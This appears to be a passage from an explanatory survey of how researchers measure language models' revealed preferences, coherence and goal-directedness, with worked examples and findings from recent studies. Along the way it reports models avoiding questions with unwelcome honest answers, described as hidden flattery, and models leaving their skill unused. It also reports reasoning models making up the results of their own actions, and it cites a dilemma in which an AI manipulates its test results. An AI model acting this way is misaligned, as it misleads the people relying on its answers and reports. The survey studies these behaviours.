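This is the noisily rational formula for two options with β = 1. The observer looks for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. Researchers often convert these numbers to the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

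Thurstone's model assumes instead that the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the mean for a parrot is 1 higher than the mean for a kayak. If both variances are 0.5, the model picks the parrot 84 per cent of the time, and if both are 2, it does so 69 per cent of the time.

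Some models also favour the option listed first, or the one listed second. If a model takes the parrot 90 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 50 per cent when it is second, the log odds are 2.2 and 0. The observer can explain both figures with a preference of 1.1 for the parrot and a bias of 1.1 towards the first position. Without the bias, the model would take the parrot 75 per cent of the time.

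Researchers measure coherence by checking how well the fitted numbers predict choices they held back. Alternatively, they count how many random triples of options form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking allows. A model that chose at random would produce a loop one time in four, because two of the eight patterns of three choices are loops. Researchers measure the strength of a model's preferences by the average distance of its choice probabilities from 50 per cent.

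### Asking models and making them choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred. Larger models' preferences formed fewer loops (A over B, B over C, but C over A), under 1 per cent for the largest, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices better. The largest models also acted on these utilities to some extent. Asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

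Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average, so the consistency extends to newer models. But according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use the models' preferences to improve their performance. A model can apparently rank an outcome highly without working harder to bring it about.

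A model's choices may also differ from the values it states. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs. They then gave the models the 3,000 dilemmas in their AIRiskDilemmas set and used another model to label the values each action served. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it ranked first in their choices.

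The rank correlation between stated and chosen priorities was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so this is better evidence that the two rankings are unrelated than that they are opposed. The models' choices were somewhat more consistent across contexts than their stated priorities were across wordings. But the dilemmas were stories, and the models did not have to carry out their choices.

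Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models from ten providers act on their choices. In each trial, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, between two questions to answer, or between two jobs of the kind people do in offices, shops and hospitals. It named its choice on the first line and then started the task. For the jobs, the researchers cut the model off after about a page, but it had no way of knowing that they would.

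More capable models again produced fewer loops when choosing questions (a correlation of −0.67 with a general capability index), and their preferences were stronger (0.51). Part of the trend came from weak models that mostly chose by position. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and loops was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for jobs, where it was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason. Those figures are suitable for judging how far to rely on a model, but the filtered ones are better for inferring its values, because an observer can't learn what the options are worth to a model that always picks the first one. Wang and colleagues also mention parallel work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that models' revealed preferences were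 only moderately coherent.

When tasks required the same length of output, more capable models were unexpectedly more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as alphabetizing words, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the models were avoiding errors. A list of 160 words has only one right order and many chances for mistakes, whereas a metaphor can't be marked wrong in the same way.

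Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was about 310 Elo points, or odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing such a question over one that was otherwise similar. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden form of flattery, in which the model avoids displeasing people by not answering. However, each model itself labelled which questions had unwelcome answers, and those questions may share some other feature that explains the avoidance.

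### Making an option slightly better

If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, she should also prefer a better apple to the same banana. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices follow this pattern. They took 100 of the descriptions that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better, to form a ladder of seven steps. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator might run from a poor one to an excellent one. They had models choose between each step and 30 other descriptions, 20 times each. A model should choose each step at least as often as the one below it, and a single drop anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure.

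On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the time. They passed more often with reasoning switched on, meaning they wrote out their thinking before answering, though GLM-4.5 was an exception.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
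| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. The middle model of the GPT-5.4 family was more coherent than the largest, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to copy larger ones may make them more coherent, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the ladders, since the models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. But the difference between two generators is obvious when they are side by side. A model that sees only one generator, next to a description of something else, may pay little attention to the generator's quality.

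The test has a weakness, because a win rate that never changes also passes. If a model always picked the first option, the win rate would be exactly 50 per cent at every step, since the researchers used both orders equally often, and the model would score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates were notably flat, and only 58 per cent of its ladder comparisons showed a statistically clear upward trend. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, although their scores rose. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models ignoring the steps more consistently.

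### Clearer values, better reading or less noise?

More coherent choices could mean that larger models have clearer values, that they understand the options better, or that they have the same values as smaller models and answer with less noise.

A reduction in noise alone could make an agent look far more coherent and its preferences look far stronger. Suppose a noisily rational agent values three options at 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, its three pairwise choices form a loop 12.7 per cent of the time, and its choice probabilities are on average 28 percentage points away from 50 per cent. At β = 3, where its choices are less noisy, loops fall to 0.4 per cent and the average distance rises to 47 points, although the agent still ranks the three options the same way.

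To test for noise, the observer could ask each question 25 times, varying the order and wording, and count only the majority answer. At β = 1, the majority answers would almost never form a loop. If the agent instead tended to choose in a loop, taking apples over bananas, bananas over cherries and cherries over apples 73 per cent of the time each, the majority answers would form one nearly every time. So if small models' majority answers form loops as rarely as large models' do, noise is enough to explain the difference in their single answers.

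The wording of the questions has to vary because repeated answers can share a bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe a simple check for one such bias, a preference for a particular answer label. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling. If two labels stand for the same option, each should get half the probability, and any difference is due to the labels.

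The observer could test for better reading by giving the small model an accurate account of each option's consequences, including those the large model works out for itself. If the small model then chooses as coherently as the large one, it had lacked understanding rather than values. The account has to be complete because seeing only a little further can reverse an agent's choice, as it did for the agent that looked three steps ahead.

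Any gap that remains after both tests would be better evidence of clearer values. The observer could then check whether the ranking predicts choices between new variations, as on the ladders, and whether the model will give something up for what it ranks highly. Even a good ranking probably won't show how much more a model values one thing than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models' numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for something, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Those judgements were about people's preferences, though, so the models' own preferences may be more orderly.

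### Could not, or did not try?

When a model does a task badly, an observer might conclude that it doesn't care about the goal. One way to check is to measure how well the goal explains the model's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The observer assumes a utility function and, trying every value of the rationality parameter β, finds the noisily rational agent with that function that best predicts the behaviour. The score is how much better this agent predicts the behaviour than random choice does.

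Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best value of β is log 2, which predicts exactly that behaviour. The score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options. The scale of the utilities doesn't matter, because the best β adjusts to it.

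But a mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. The score measures how strongly the cheese governs the mouse's behaviour, so the observer has to find out separately whether the mouse wants it. MacDermott and colleagues note that the observer could make the score negative when the mouse gets the cheese less often than it would by chance. That is reasonable for most mice, but it assumes that the mouse is not a negated twin, which wants to avoid the cheese and reliably fails.

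The score also can't show whether the mouse has a weak desire for cheese or a poor sense of smell. If its sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time, it may still always go where it smells cheese. An observer who knew what it smelled each time could measure its behaviour against the smell instead of the cheese's actual location, and the mouse would then get the full 0.69.

With a language model, the observer often can't see what the model has noticed, but she can test its skills one at a time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

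(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its skills − random performance)

If the mouse's nose is right 80 per cent of the time and the mouse finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is right 95 per cent of the time, the same success rate scores 0.3 / 0.45, or 0.67, because the mouse could have done better.

The researchers tested eight models in a simulated world of up to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent. In a separate task, they asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The difference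 between this builder's towers and the model's showed how much skill the model had left unused.

Most models fell short of using all their skill, and every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their skill. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its measuring skill allowed.

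This detects a lack of effort better than the result alone does, but it depends on the model trying hard in the separate tests. A model that held back equally in those tests and in the large task would appear to be doing its best. The separate tests must also cover every skill the large task needs. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood how to combine the steps, though on three of the four main tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model may also have learned in training to finish quickly or keep its answers short. If so, it did not fail because it lacked goals, and the fact that it measured each block only once is evidence of what else it was trained to do.

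All eight models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the reasoning models that have since become common.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

The observer can also ask a model the same question many times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

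error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model can therefore reduce both its bias and its variance and still become more incoherent by this measure. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the total error drops from 10 to 4, but the share from variance rises from 40 to 75 per cent.

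In one study, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and collected at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this. But the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

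Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

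These results are compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because a model can rank outcomes more consistently and make fewer mistakes while its remaining mistakes become more random. They are also compatible with the benefit of reasoning on the ladders. Hägele and colleagues found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, while an attempt that happened to run long was more likely to go wrong unpredictably. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the variance, as expected, but a model that has already deleted a file can't average over several attempts.

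Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of capable AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. That seems reasonable for the variable part of the error. But they treat bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, when it can also come from limited capabilities. If an agent always takes the blue exit because it can't see the better orange one, its error is entirely bias, even though its goal is fine. Similarly, a model that repeats the same mistake 30 times may lack a skill, which the observer could check by testing that skill separately.

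The measure also needs a right answer, so it doesn't directly apply to choices without one, such as between a parrot and a kayak. Hägele and colleagues believe that training had aimed models at roughly the right objective in the tasks they used. Where training hasn't done so, they expect the opposite result, with bias making up most of the error as models become more capable.
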